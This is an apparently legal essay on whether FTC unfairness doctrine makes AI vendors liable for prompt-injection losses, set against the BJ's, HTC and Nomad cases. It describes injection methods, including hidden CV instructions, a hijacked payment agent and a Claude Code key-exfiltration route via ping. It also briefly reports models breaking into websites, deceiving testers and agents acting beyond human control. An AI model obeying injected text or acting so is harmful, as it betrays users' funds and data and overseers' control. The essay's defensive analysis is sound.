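# Whether the FTC's unfairness doctrine makes AI vendors liable when prompt injection harms their users

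## Prompt injection and the test for an unfair practice

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker places instructions where the system will read them, such as in a web page, an email or a shared document, and the system follows them as if they came from its user or operator. The attack has grown more serious since companies began to sell agents, AI systems that act for a user through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment account. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions can give away the user's files or money.

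Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a US law that forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, might make a company liable for such a loss. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, has used the ban on unfair practices for two decades against companies that protected their customers' data poorly. Whether the ban also covers a company whose AI agent carries out an attacker's instructions depends on how the attack works and on the three-condition test that Congress added to the statute in 1994.

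### One stream of text

Most software keeps commands separate from data, and attackers can exploit software that doesn't. In the 1990s, they discovered that they could type a database command into a field on a web page and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this weakness, called SQL injection after the database language, by sending the command and the visitor's entry separately, so that the database never runs the entry as a command.

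Language models have no such cure. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside text all enter the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from everything before it. Nothing in the sequence reliably marks which parts the model should obey. Developers can train a model to favour some parts over others, or label the outside text, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

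David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the system to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the candidate, and the system may do so. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a July 2026 lawyers' survey by Bush and Gray, cites a study of nearly 200,000 real CVs in which about 1% contained hidden injections. More than 90% of those injections added invented skills or jobs and contained no commands, so a filter that looks for commands would miss most of them.

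Only indirect prompt injection is at issue here. Bush and Gray use that term for instructions hidden in material that the model takes in later. They call it direct injection when users word their own requests to get a model past its restrictions, for instance to extract passwords, and a client note from the law firm Foley & Lardner applies "prompt injection" to this direct kind. The difference matters in law because a user who tricks a chatbot has brought about the result, while a user whose agent reads a poisoned email did not ask for it and may never see the text that did the damage.

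This pattern is an example of what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and therefore advises developers to assume that a successful injection does whatever harm the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

### The mailbox example

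The mailbox example, an invented case, shows who is involved. A user has connected an agent to her mailbox and payment account, and she asks it to find and pay the plumber's bill. A stranger has sent her an email telling the agent to pay $900 to another account, and the agent does so.

The attacker is the stranger, who wrote one email and never directly accessed the agent or the account. The user asked for one payment, and the agent made a different one using permissions she had granted. The deployer is the company that built a model into the product, connected it to mailboxes and payment accounts, and offered it to her. The model provider is the company that trained and supplied the model. One company may be both, and "AI vendor" means either one where the difference does not matter.

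An agent that ignored all instructions in emails could not pay the plumber's bill, which also comes by email from outside and contains a sum and an account number that the agent has to act on. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether the approval is real, which it cannot tell from the wording. A safeguard that blocked all outside text would stop genuine refunds as well as fraudulent ones.

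The same researchers tested how well an email agent keeps to its user's limits. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in only one clause. One version included a false claim that the assistant already had authority to reply, and the other included only a remark that an automated reply would be fine. When the user had asked only for a summary, an agent built on the model Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply anyway in 54.0% of cases with the false claim and 49.8% without it. The model is now old, and sending an acknowledgement is much less serious than sending $900. Still, the small gap suggests that the agent went wrong mainly by losing track of the user's limits, and that the false claim added little.

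### What makes a practice unfair

The stranger in the mailbox example is a thief, but Section 5 applies to the vendor only if the vendor has also done something the statute forbids. The test for unfairness is in 15 U.S.C. 45(n). A practice is unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", if those consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and if "countervailing benefits" to them or to competition do not outweigh it. The practice judged would be the vendor's own conduct, such as offering an agent that can pay new accounts based on unchecked mail.

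Congress arrived at this wording slowly. It declined to list forbidden practices when it passed the original act in 1914, since any list would soon be out of date, and in 1938 it extended the ban to unfair acts that injure consumers. By 1964 the FTC was considering whether a practice injured consumers, offended public policy, or was unethical. The Supreme Court quoted these three factors with apparent approval in 1972, in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson*. During the 1970s the agency relied heavily on public policy, which a later FTC speech describes as a misuse of its power that dismayed Congress.

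The FTC answered in 1980 with a letter to two senators, signed by all five commissioners and now known as the Unfairness Policy Statement. The agency made unjustified consumer injury the main ground for calling a practice unfair. It would treat public policy mostly as evidence of injury, and it dropped unethical conduct as an independent ground, having never relied on it alone. Congress then wrote the statement's account of injury into law. *Civil Government Enforcement*, a chapter of the treatise Antitrust Law Developments, traces the present text to the FTC Act Amendments of 1994. The statute follows the statement so closely that the statement remains the best guide to what the statute's phrases mean.

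Substantial injury usually means lost money, though unwarranted risks to health or safety can also count. The commissioners excluded trivial and speculative harm and, in ordinary cases, emotional distress. They added in a footnote that harm may be substantial if it is small but affects many people, or if the practice raises a significant risk of concrete harm. On that reading, the FTC could base a case on the losses of everyone who used the same agent, rather than on one user's $900, and perhaps also on the risk to users not yet attacked.

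The requirement that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury comes from a preference for letting buyers make their own choices. The commissioners expected people to compare products and reject bad ones, and meant to intervene when a seller interfered with that choice, for example by withholding critical facts about a product's performance. They also recognized that almost any injury can be avoided in some sense. A buyer could hire experts to test every product beforehand, but that is too expensive to be practical for most people. The user in the mailbox example could have read all her mail before giving the agent access, but she would then have done most of the work she wanted the agent to do. A vendor would reply that she could have checked the payee or paid the plumber herself.

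Countervailing benefits are what consumers or competition gain from the practice, including the cost saved by leaving out a safeguard. The commissioners said they would condemn a practice only if it did harm on balance, and would count the burdens of a remedy on society as well as on the company, including weaker incentives to innovate. The FTC would therefore weigh the expected losses from injection against the value of an agent that pays bills unaided, and against the speed and convenience users would lose if the deployer added the missing precaution. The benefit of omitting the precaution looks small if the agent would only have to ask a single question before paying an account it has never paid before, but it is large if the only effective precaution is to stop the agent from reading mail.

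Section 5 also prohibits deception, which the FTC defines as a material claim, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. Unlike in an unfairness case, the agency does not have to weigh the injury against any benefits or show that consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. If the deployer had advertised that its agent never acts on instructions from strangers, the FTC could bring a deception case because the product did not match the advertisement. If the deployer promised nothing about strangers' emails and left out nothing that a reasonable buyer needed to know, the FTC would have to rely on unfairness.

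### How unfairness reached data security

In its early data security cases, the FTC charged companies with deception for falsely promising, in privacy policies or similar notices, to protect their customers' information. That changed in June 2005 with its case against BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of membership stores. The law firm Kelley Drye told clients in *FTC Settles Landmark Data Security Breach Case* that this was the first time the agency had alleged a violation solely because a business failed to keep proper safeguards.

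When a member of BJ's Wholesale Club paid by card, the store's network collected the name, card number and expiry date from the magnetic stripe and sent them to the bank for approval. The wireless scanners that staff used to count stock ran on the same network. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of BJ's Wholesale Club, Inc* (2005), lists five failures. BJ's did not encrypt the card data, and it kept the data in files that anyone could open with a well-known default password. It did not use readily available measures to protect its wireless access points, and it lacked adequate means of detecting intruders. It also stored card data for up to 30 days when it had no further use for them, against the banks' rules. A hacker could therefore have joined the network over the wireless link and read the files.

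Fraudsters used counterfeit copies of members' cards to buy several million dollars' worth of goods, and banks had to cancel and reissue thousands of cards. According to the FTC's settlement announcement, banks and credit unions had about $13 million in outstanding claims against the company by May 2005.

The FTC made its charge in one paragraph of the complaint. It alleged that the lack of reasonable security had caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that no benefits offset it. The complaint does not estimate what encryption would have cost BJ's or explain how the agency weighed the injury against any benefits. *FTC Settles Another Case for Failure to Use Reasonable Security* (2005), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objected that it was hard to tell what BJ's had done wrong by the standards of its industry, apart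 from getting caught, and that every business handling credit cards should worry. This is a fair objection to the complaint's reasoning, but it is weaker on the facts, since the agency did allege that BJ's used a default password and broke the banks' own rules.

The FTC meant the case to be read broadly. On the day it announced the settlement, its chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras, told a Senate committee that Section 5 requires companies holding sensitive data to have procedures to secure it if failing to do so is likely to cause substantial injury (Arnold & Porter, *Recent FTC Enforcement Activity and Congressional Testimony*, 2005). The standard that grew out of such cases is called reasonable security, and it requires safeguards in proportion to the risk, the sensitivity of the data and the cost of protection. *“Reasonable” cybersecurity in forty-seven cases* (Messieh, 2024) counts 47 FTC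 cases over unfair or deceptive cybersecurity practices by June 2024.

BJ's is relevant to the mailbox example mainly because the FTC charged the company even though a criminal directly caused the loss. The comparison is weaker on remedies, because every failure on the FTC's list had a known fix in 2004, whereas David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. If an FTC complaint said only that the vendor failed to prevent injection, the vendor could answer that no vendor can. The agency would do better to name particular precautions that the vendor left out, as it did with BJ's.

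### From investigation to consent order

Only the FTC can bring a case under Section 5, because the statute gives injured consumers no right to sue. According to the agency's overview of its powers (FTC, 2025), an investigation normally starts out of public view with a civil investigative demand. This is the agency's form of subpoena in consumer protection matters, and it can require documents, testimony and written answers. The company may ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If it still refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

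If the commissioners then have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, they may issue a complaint. The complaint is an accusation, which the company can contest before an administrative law judge, then before the full Commission, and finally in a federal court of appeals. The agency can also skip its own tribunal and ask a federal district court for an injunction.

BJ's did neither and settled. A company that settles accepts an order without admitting liability and gives up its right to court review, and the FTC usually takes public comments for 30 days before making the order final. The commissioners voted 5 to 0 to accept the BJ's agreement, took comments until 16 July 2005 and issued the complaint on 20 September. The company had to set up a full information security programme and have an independent professional audit it every other year for 20 years. The announced terms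 included no fine. A first violation of Section 5 does not ordinarily carry one, and civil penalties apply when a company violates a final order or one of the FTC's formal rules.

BJ's settled with the FTC without any finding that it had violated the act. No judge heard evidence, BJ's admitted nothing, and the commissioners had declared only that they had reason to believe there was a violation. Kelley Drye nonetheless began its note by saying that BJ's "was found to have violated" the act. This mistake is common, and it matters for AI vendors because so much of the FTC's data security law consists of settlements like this one.

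A consent order binds only the company that signs it, and a federal court can penalize that company for each violation. The FTC can seek penalties from other companies only if it has already determined in a litigated proceeding that the practice is unfair or deceptive and issued a final order, and only if the company actually knew the practice was unlawful. A consent order does not meet the first requirement. Suppose the FTC settled with one deployer over the mailbox example and required it to add a confirmation step before payments. A rival selling the same kind of agent without that step would not have violated the order and would owe no penalty. To hold the rival liable, the FTC would need to bring a new case, in which the rival could argue that the agency's theory was wrong.

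Consent orders shape behaviour because lawyers learn from them what the commissioners are willing to charge. Arnold & Porter, for example, published an advisory on BJ's within eleven days. But a long run of settlements shows a steady enforcement policy, which would not bind a court applying the three conditions to an AI agent.

### No decided case on injection

As of early December 2026, no FTC complaint or court ruling appears to have treated a prompt injection as an unfair practice. The agency is still investigating, and the incidents involved are of a different kind. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, each more than 50 pages long, about security incidents, safeguards and marketing. The demands followed episodes in which unreleased models had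 broken into websites or behaved deceptively during tests.

Two suits filed in California in November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law also concern agents that misbehaved without being prompted by an outsider. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought with three other organisations against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, describes agents "acting without human control". The state's attorney general sued OpenAI over test agents that reached outside systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026).

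In court cases about prompt injection, the accused has been the alleged attacker. Bush and Gray describe a Brazilian labour court that fined two lawyers R$84,000 in May 2026 for hiding white-on-white instructions to the court's AI system in a petition, although the system had detected and blocked them. They also discuss *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, in which a medical information company accused a competitor of using injected prompts to extract its trade secrets. OpenEvidence later dropped the trade secret claim, and the rest of the case is on hold for mediation. Neither case raised what a vendor owes a user whose agent an attacker has misdirected. Foley & Lardner thought the legal basis for liability was unclear when companies fail to test their models against such attacks. The firm suggested negligence, product liability or a future law, but did not list Section 5.

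The FTC's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, maintains that existing law already covers what companies' agents do. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* quotes him as saying at an event on 25 September 2026 that if "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Ferguson was speaking of companies that blame their agents for results the companies caused. In the mailbox example, the attacker told the tool to pay, and Ferguson's remark does not settle whether the vendor is also liable.

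## HTC America: software that lent its permissions to other programs

In February 2013 the FTC announced a settlement with HTC America, a maker of smartphones and tablets, over apps that would use their own permissions to carry out requests from any other program. It was the agency's first case against a device manufacturer. It is probably the FTC data security case most similar to prompt injection, because the flaw was that software acted on instructions from the wrong party.

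### Apps that took orders from other apps

Android, Google's operating system for phones, restricts apps' access to sensitive functions such as the microphone and text messages. At the time, an app had to declare which of these functions it would use, and the user had to accept the list before installing the app. HTC added its own apps to its Android phones, and the FTC's *Complaint* is mostly about what those apps would do for other apps.

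An app that had never requested access to the microphone could switch it on by sending a command to HTC's voice recorder. Other HTC apps would reveal the user's location or send text messages in the same way. Another could download and install software from any server, so a malicious app could use it to install more malicious apps without the user seeing a permissions screen. The FTC put the number of affected devices at about 18.3 million.

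HTC's logging tools, which collected data for diagnosing faults, had a related weakness. Any app with internet access could make one of these tools, installed on about 12.5 million phones, send out the data it had collected, including the contents of text messages. An app could use another of the tools to send texts that never appeared in the user's outbox.

The FTC traced all this to five failures that lasted until at least November 2011. HTC had no adequate programme for assessing the security of its products. It gave its engineers too little guidance and training, and it did not test its devices for vulnerabilities. Its programmers did not follow well-known secure programming practices, some of which Android's guides described. It had no process for handling reports of flaws from outside researchers, which delayed repairs.

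Of the five failures the FTC alleged against HTC, only the one about programming practices concerns the code itself. The FTC could allege the other four against an AI vendor without showing that prompt injection can be fully prevented, since a company can test its agent and respond to researchers' reports even if some attacks will always succeed.

### A charge based on risk

The FTC alleged that consumers were "at risk of financial and physical injury", but it did not allege that anyone had exploited the flaws. To support the claim of risk, it pointed to what criminals were already doing on other phones. Toll fraud, in which malware texts premium numbers and the charges appear on the user's bill, was one of the most common types of Android malware. According to Arnold & Porter's *How About Them Apps* (2013), someone asked the agency in a Twitter chat whether there was evidence that consumers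 had lost data. The FTC answered that it had brought the case because of the "risk" of substantial harm and HTC's allegedly deceptive practices.

Under the approach it took with HTC, the FTC could bring a case against an AI vendor over a prompt injection flaw that researchers had demonstrated but no attacker had yet used. HTC settled, so no judge considered whether a risk of harm is enough for liability when no loss has occurred. Other companies later took that question to court.

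One of the three counts alleged unfairness, and the other two alleged deception. HTC had told users in its manuals that they would learn what an app needed access to before installing it, and had implied in its error-reporting tool that location data would stay on the phone unless the user ticked a box. The FTC could therefore have relied on the deception counts if its unfairness theory had failed.

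### The confused deputy

Felt, Wang and colleagues had described this type of flaw in *Permission Re-Delegation* in 2011 and classed it as a special case of the confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short account of an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. It also wrote debugging notes to any file a user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

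Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the user who ran it and some from the operators, and it could not tell the operating system which of the two it was using for a given file. Hardy adds that checking file names would not have helped much, because users had good reasons to name files in other directories and the billing file was not the only one that needed protection.

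HTC's voice recorder was a deputy of this kind, and so is the agent in the mailbox example. The agent can pay money out of the user's account because she connected it, while the stranger has no such access. Once the stranger's email has misled the agent, it asks the payment tool to send the $900, and the tool does so because the request comes from an agent with valid access. The user did not agree to the payment or to the agent taking instructions from strangers, just as HTC's customers did not agree to the recording or to another app's use of the microphone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes injection in the same terms, as outside content that borrows the user's authority.

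The two cases differ in what the victim did. The user in the mailbox example connected her payment account herself. A vendor would call that consent, but she consented only to payments she had asked for. On the other hand, the attacker on an HTC phone first had to get a malicious app onto it, usually by persuading the owner to install one, while the stranger in the mailbox example only had to send an email.

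Felt and colleagues also noticed that app developers had little incentive to prevent re-delegation, because the consequences did not fall on the deputy. The phone's owner, not HTC, paid for the premium texts. An AI vendor is in a similar position if the user bears the loss when its agent pays a thief, which is a reason for the law to intervene.

### The missing permission check

The analogy to prompt injection is weakest on the fix. The FTC alleged that HTC could have fixed the vulnerability with "a few lines of permission check code". When another app sent the voice recorder a command, this code would have checked whether the app had permission to use the microphone and refused the command if it did not. The check works because the command comes from an identifiable program with its own list of permissions. Users would have lost almost nothing, since an app with the right permission could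 still have used the recorder. The FTC therefore had few countervailing benefits to weigh.

Nobody can write that permission check for a language model, because the model cannot reliably distinguish a stranger's words from the user's. David C therefore thinks developers can fix a classical confused deputy but not a language model that acts as one. The check from the HTC case would not work at the payment tool either, because it would test whether the agent has permission to pay, and the agent does.

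An AI vendor could therefore argue that HTC left out a known remedy and that none exists for prompt injection. It might add that its competitors' agents have the same weakness, but HTC's case suggests that this second argument is weaker. Felt and colleagues found 15 re-delegation flaws in 5 of the 16 core apps that came with Android itself. They also looked at 50 randomly chosen apps that accepted messages from other apps, and only one checked the sender's permissions while running to protect a background component, though developers could also set such limits in a file that came with the app. The FTC still called the practices HTC had neglected "commonly-accepted", and it charged HTC even though others neglected them too.

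### Moving the check outside the model

The check can be outside the model, which answers the first argument. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an app. The model can request any action, but separate, ordinary software compares each request with a set of rules and blocks what the rules forbid, regardless of what caused the request.

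The simplest such rule, from an online discussion that David C cites with approval, is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Felt and colleagues had built much the same thing for Android, where their system cut a deputy's permissions once a less privileged app had contacted it. Under this rule, the agent in the mailbox example could no longer pay anyone after reading the stranger's email, because the stranger has no right to pay from that account. But the plumber has no such right either, so the agent could not pay the bill he emailed.

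A finer check looks at the details of each request. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and one from the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer decide which tools an agent may use, but by default none checks whether the account or amount is allowed before a payment runs. In a test with a mock payment system, LangChain carried out a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. A filter placed in front of the tool refused the same request because the account was not on a list the operator had written beforehand.

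This is the closest modern parallel to HTC's missing code. The filter's decision procedure is about twenty lines long and works the same way whether or not the model has been fooled. But the audit covers only what the toolkits do by default. A deployer can add its own check, so the FTC would have to show that the particular deployer had not. Someone also has to keep the list of accounts up to date, which is more work than HTC's programmers faced.

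Some real flaws look even more like HTC's. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes one in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It needed a person's approval for many of the commands that could send data to unknown places, but by mistake it could run the network command ping without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file could get it to read a developer's secret keys and send them out through ping. Anthropic had left a gap in its permission system, which it could close without solving prompt injection.

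### How far the reply goes

If an agent pays bills from a list of approved accounts, the list won't include a plumber the user has just hired. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, try to avoid lists by tracking where each part of a request came from. If a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to her boss, the page is allowed to supply the text of the message but not the recipient's address. Their monitor enforces this rule. In tests with the three strongest models, it stopped every attack, but the agents completed fewer than half of their tasks.

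An account number, like a recipient's address, determines where the money goes. The plumber's number and the stranger's both arrive in emails from outside, so the monitor would block both unless a trusted procedure verified the plumber's. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that every fixed rule has this problem, since an attacker can always make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true.

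Their argument is informal and concerns whether a fixed rule can stop every attack of this kind without blocking legitimate requests. Section 5 does not require such a rule. Under the reasonable security standard, a vendor that skipped an affordable check could not excuse itself by showing that the check would have missed some other attack. The argument does help the vendor on countervailing benefits, because a payment check will sometimes delay a genuine bill or interrupt the user with a question, whereas HTC's permission check would have inconvenienced hardly anyone.

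How much this matters depends on what the agent does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an Android app has a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. A general-purpose agent takes on whatever its user describes, and nobody yet knows how to turn such descriptions reliably into exact rules. A vendor can write a rule for payments to new accounts without knowing the task, but writing one for an agent that reads, edits and forwards documents is much harder. David C advises that in such cases, a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. The FTC could try to build a case on that advice, but it would have to argue that the vendor should not have sold the agent for that purpose at all. A court would then weigh everything the agent does for its users against the losses.

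HTC also had a weaker argument than most AI vendors that its users could have avoided the harm. Owners had not chosen the apps, which came with the phone, and could not remove them. The FTC added that consumers had "little, if any, reason to know" of the danger. People usually choose to use agents, and many vendors warn them, so whether they could have avoided the harm is less clear.

### What HTC had to do

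The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2013) became final on 25 June 2013, and HTC neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The company had 30 days to release patches for the listed flaws on devices with an operating system version from December 2010 or later, and it had to tell users how to install them. FTC staff called this a "first-of-its-kind remedy". Like BJ's, HTC also had to run a security programme with outside assessments for 20 years. The order required no payment, but each later violation could cost up to $16,000.

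An order like HTC's would suit some prompt injection flaws better than others. HTC's patches dealt with a short list of defects that the FTC had described in an attachment, and HTC finished that part of its work when it released them. The FTC could write a similar order for a missing payment check or an unguarded command. It could not sensibly order a vendor to patch a model so that it never again follows a stranger's instructions. For that risk, the FTC would have to rely on the vendor's continuing duty to assess risks and maintain reasonable safeguards.

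The order also did not require HTC to find or fix vulnerabilities in other companies' software unless they resulted from HTC's own "integration, modification, or customization". A deployer that builds an agent on another company's model could cite that clause to disclaim responsibility for the model's tendency to follow injected text. It would find it harder to disclaim responsibility for connecting the model to a payment account without a safeguard, since that is integration.

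## Nomad: a service that acted on messages it had not checked

In December 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with Illusory Systems, a Utah firm that traded as Nomad and ran a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. After a faulty update, the service carried out messages without checking that they were genuine, so anyone who sent one could take other people's deposits. Hackers used the flaw to take about $186 million, whereas the FTC never alleged that anyone had exploited HTC's flaws. The FTC accused Nomad of failing to limit the loss as well as failing to prevent it. The accusation about limiting the loss matters for prompt injection because a vendor can limit the damage from attacks that it cannot prevent.

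### The faulty update

A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, and an asset recorded on one blockchain cannot move directly to another. Nomad's Token Bridge, which opened in January 2022, worked around this with smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically when certain conditions are met. A user sent the bridge assets and a message specifying where the equivalent value should go. The bridge locked the assets and issued tokens of the same value on the other blockchain. It therefore held a large pool of deposits, which it released according to the messages it received.

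On 21 June 2022 Nomad updated one of its contracts in response to a security audit. According to the FTC's complaint, the new code interacted with an existing entry in the contract's settings, and the contract stopped authenticating messages properly. It would execute any message it had not already processed. Hackers first exploited this on 1 August. As word of the method spread, people sent hundreds of near-identical transactions and emptied the bridge within hours. Some were "white hat" hackers who took assets to keep them from thieves. Nomad recovered about $37.5 million, but users still lost more than $100 million.

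Neither the stranger in the mailbox example nor the people who sent these messages had a right to the money. In both cases, software that could move the money acted on a message without establishing that the sender was entitled to give the order. An attack on an agent could also be copied, as this one was. Someone who writes an email that misleads one user's agent can send it to every other user of the same agent, and losses of $900 each would soon add up.

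The main difference is that Nomad's flaw was an ordinary bug with a known fix. Nomad had meant the contract to authenticate each message, and a programmer could repair that check, whereas an agent's developer has no such check to repair. The FTC alleged that Nomad had cheap and readily available ways to avoid its failures or reduce their effects. It could allege the same about some of the ways an AI vendor can catch and limit attacks, but not about fixing the underlying weakness.

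### Six failures, applied to an agent

The FTC listed six failures and alleged that each departed from widely accepted practices or norms. The first was that Nomad had mostly tested "happy-path" scenarios, in which it sent a contract valid messages and confirmed that the contract accepted them. It had not tested whether the contract would also accept certain invalid messages, although the FTC considered these "reasonably foreseeable". Hostile emails are just as foreseeable to a company that sells an agent for reading mail, so a vendor that had tested its agent only on legitimate emails would be in much the same position as Nomad.

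However, test results for an agent are harder to interpret. A contract either accepts a forged message or rejects it, and a single well-chosen test might have exposed Nomad's bug. An agent may ignore an injected instruction nine times and follow it the tenth, so testing gives the vendor a failure rate, and the vendor has to decide whether that rate is low enough for an agent with access to money. Nomad introduced its bug while responding to an audit, so the vendor also has to repeat the tests after each update, including updates meant to improve security. A deployer that uses another company's model would also need to retest whenever the provider changes the model.

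Like HTC, Nomad had no clear process for receiving and handling vulnerability reports. An AI vendor might have one for ordinary bugs but dismiss a successful injection as a model error, so the report never reaches anyone who can act on it. Such a report may reveal a gap the vendor can close, like the unguarded ping command in Claude Code, or lead the vendor to switch off a tool until it has a better safeguard.

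The FTC also alleged that Nomad had no written security plan and no adequate process for responding to an incident. During the attack, the company had to rely on an engineer who was on a plane, exchanging snippets of code by chat with the manager on duty. They shut the bridge down only after its funds were gone. An AI vendor's plan would need to specify who may disconnect the agent from payment accounts, and how to find and warn other users who received the same email.

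The allegation that Nomad had too few security staff is the hardest to apply to other companies, because the FTC did not say how many would have been enough. It did allege that Nomad knew it needed someone "who has deployed smart contracts to production and hardened them", and that Nomad opened the bridge before hardening its contracts. Nomad was a young company, and an advertisement attached to the complaint announced its seed funding, but the FTC did not treat its youth as an excuse. A small deployer that builds an agent on a large provider's model could face the same criticism if nobody on its staff understood prompt injection. It could reduce the risk by leaving payments out of the product until it hired someone who did.

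The two remaining failures are the most useful to the FTC in an injection case. One was that Nomad lacked sufficient means, such as automated systems, to detect unusual transactions. It learned of the attack from a social media user, and its lead engineers at first debated whether the screenshots were fake. In the mailbox example, the user sees only her own account, but the deployer may be able to see that 200 agents have started paying the same unfamiliar account within an hour. Ordinary software can detect that pattern without judging the wording of any email. It would miss a thief who attacks one user once, and it would be less effective against document theft because an attacker can easily send each batch to a new email address.

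Nomad also lacked "circuit breakers" or a "kill switch" that could stop the bridge at once when suspicious transactions appeared. The FTC said these technologies would "mitigate critical loss of user funds", so it treated limits on loss as part of reasonable security. This weakens a vendor's argument that nobody can prevent injection, because the vendor could still cap daily payments to new accounts, hold those payments for a few hours, or suspend them all when its monitoring raises an alarm.

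Some of these measures would save less for an agent's users than they would have for Nomad's. Nomad's deposits were in one pool, so shutting the bridge early would have protected whatever was left. Losses from an injected email are scattered over many accounts, and the first user loses her $900 before anyone has reason to suspect an attack. A kill switch would protect only the users the attacker had not yet reached, while a delay on new payees could also protect the first user. A vendor would argue that it should be liable only for losses the missing measure would have stopped. It would also count against the measure any genuine bills delayed by false alarms.

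### Warnings from inside the company

Much of the complaint concerns what people at Nomad already knew. Months before the attack, an engineer told the chief executive that a serious earlier vulnerability had reached users because of a lack of testing, and blamed the rush to release code. A possible business partner warned that upgrades were risky and could make funds unrecoverable. A senior engineer proposed circuit breakers to the chief operating officer and others. Nomad had also written on a marketing page about the "absurdity of letting $100M exit in one transaction without any circuit breakers".

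The unfairness test has no knowledge requirement, so the FTC did not have to prove that anyone had warned Nomad. But the FTC included these episodes in its unfairness count. They suggest that the danger was foreseeable and that the company had considered specific precautions but not adopted them. Nomad could hardly have argued that nobody in its position would have thought of circuit breakers, because its own engineer had proposed them.

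Similar evidence about an AI vendor would vary in strength. Public warnings about prompt injection, such as David C's, make it easy to show that a vendor knew of the general risk. But a warning that any agent can be misled does not identify a precaution the vendor should have taken. Evidence would be much more damaging if it showed a manager rejecting an engineer's proposal for a confirmation step for new payees because it would slow the agent down. The FTC could obtain messages like these through a civil investigative demand.

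Other messages contradicted Nomad's advertising. When a bug in the bridge's web interface cost a user some funds, an employee suggested a refund, but executives refused because a refund would lead more people to make claims. The chief executive internally described the product as a free interface to a protocol "that may have bugs / issues", while the company publicly quoted him as saying "We're secure... period". If an AI vendor advertised its agent as safe while its staff described prompt injection as unsolved, the FTC could use the same contrast in a deception case.

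Using internal warnings in this way may make people less willing to write them down. Consensys, a blockchain software company, raised a related concern in its comments on the settlement. It feared that rigid rules might deter developers from openly sharing information about vulnerabilities, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Consensys Pushes for Balanced Cybersecurity Rules in FTC’s Nomad Case* (2026). The concern has some force for AI vendors, whose staff need to discuss weaknesses they cannot fully remove. However, the messages hurt Nomad mainly because it had not acted on them. A vendor that recorded a warning and then added a payment limit would have good evidence of reasonable security.

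### An unfairness case under Ferguson

The two sitting commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, voted 2 to 0 to accept the settlement for public comment. Their votes matter because the agency under Ferguson has presented itself as restrained. According to Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*, its leaders stressed in 2025 that they had moved away from novel theories under Section 5, although the agency remained active on AI and data security. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Year in Review* adds that the agency openly backed the White House's goal of American leadership in AI. An AI vendor might conclude that the current FTC would act against it only for false advertising.

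The FTC's complaint against Nomad charged unfair security practices in one count and false claims about security in another, so the unfairness count did not depend on what Nomad had promised. That count is broader than the one against BJ's, which concerned stolen card data. Nomad's users lost deposits, and the FTC based the count on the company's "software development practices". An AI agent tricked by prompt injection into paying a stranger causes the same kind of loss, even if it reveals no personal information.

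The deception count, however, was strong. Nomad had called its product "security-first" and promised to keep users' funds safe. CyberScoop's *Illusory Systems settles with FTC over 2022 cryptocurrency hack* described the FTC as focusing on how the company had presented the bridge to customers. In the FTC's announcement, Christopher Mufarrige, director of its Bureau of Consumer Protection, said that the law requires reasonable security measures and that companies should keep their security promises. The case does not show that this FTC would bring an unfairness count alone against a vendor that had advertised its agent modestly.

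The FTC also did not explain in any detail how the unfairness test applied. As in BJ's, it stated the conditions in a single sentence, without estimating what circuit breakers would have cost or saying why users could not have avoided the loss. Nomad neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no judge examined them. If the FTC brought a similar case over prompt injection, it could avoid appearing to rely on a novel theory by concentrating on poor testing and missing payment limits, which it has already treated as security failures.

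### The terms of the proposed order

FTC data security settlements usually bar the company from misrepresenting its security. They also require it to run a written security programme, pay for regular outside assessments, keep records and report to the FTC on its compliance. Lawyers at Covington, writing on Inside Privacy, note that the programme and the assessments have often appeared in earlier settlements. The Nomad order includes all of these terms and adds some that fit a company holding its customers' money.

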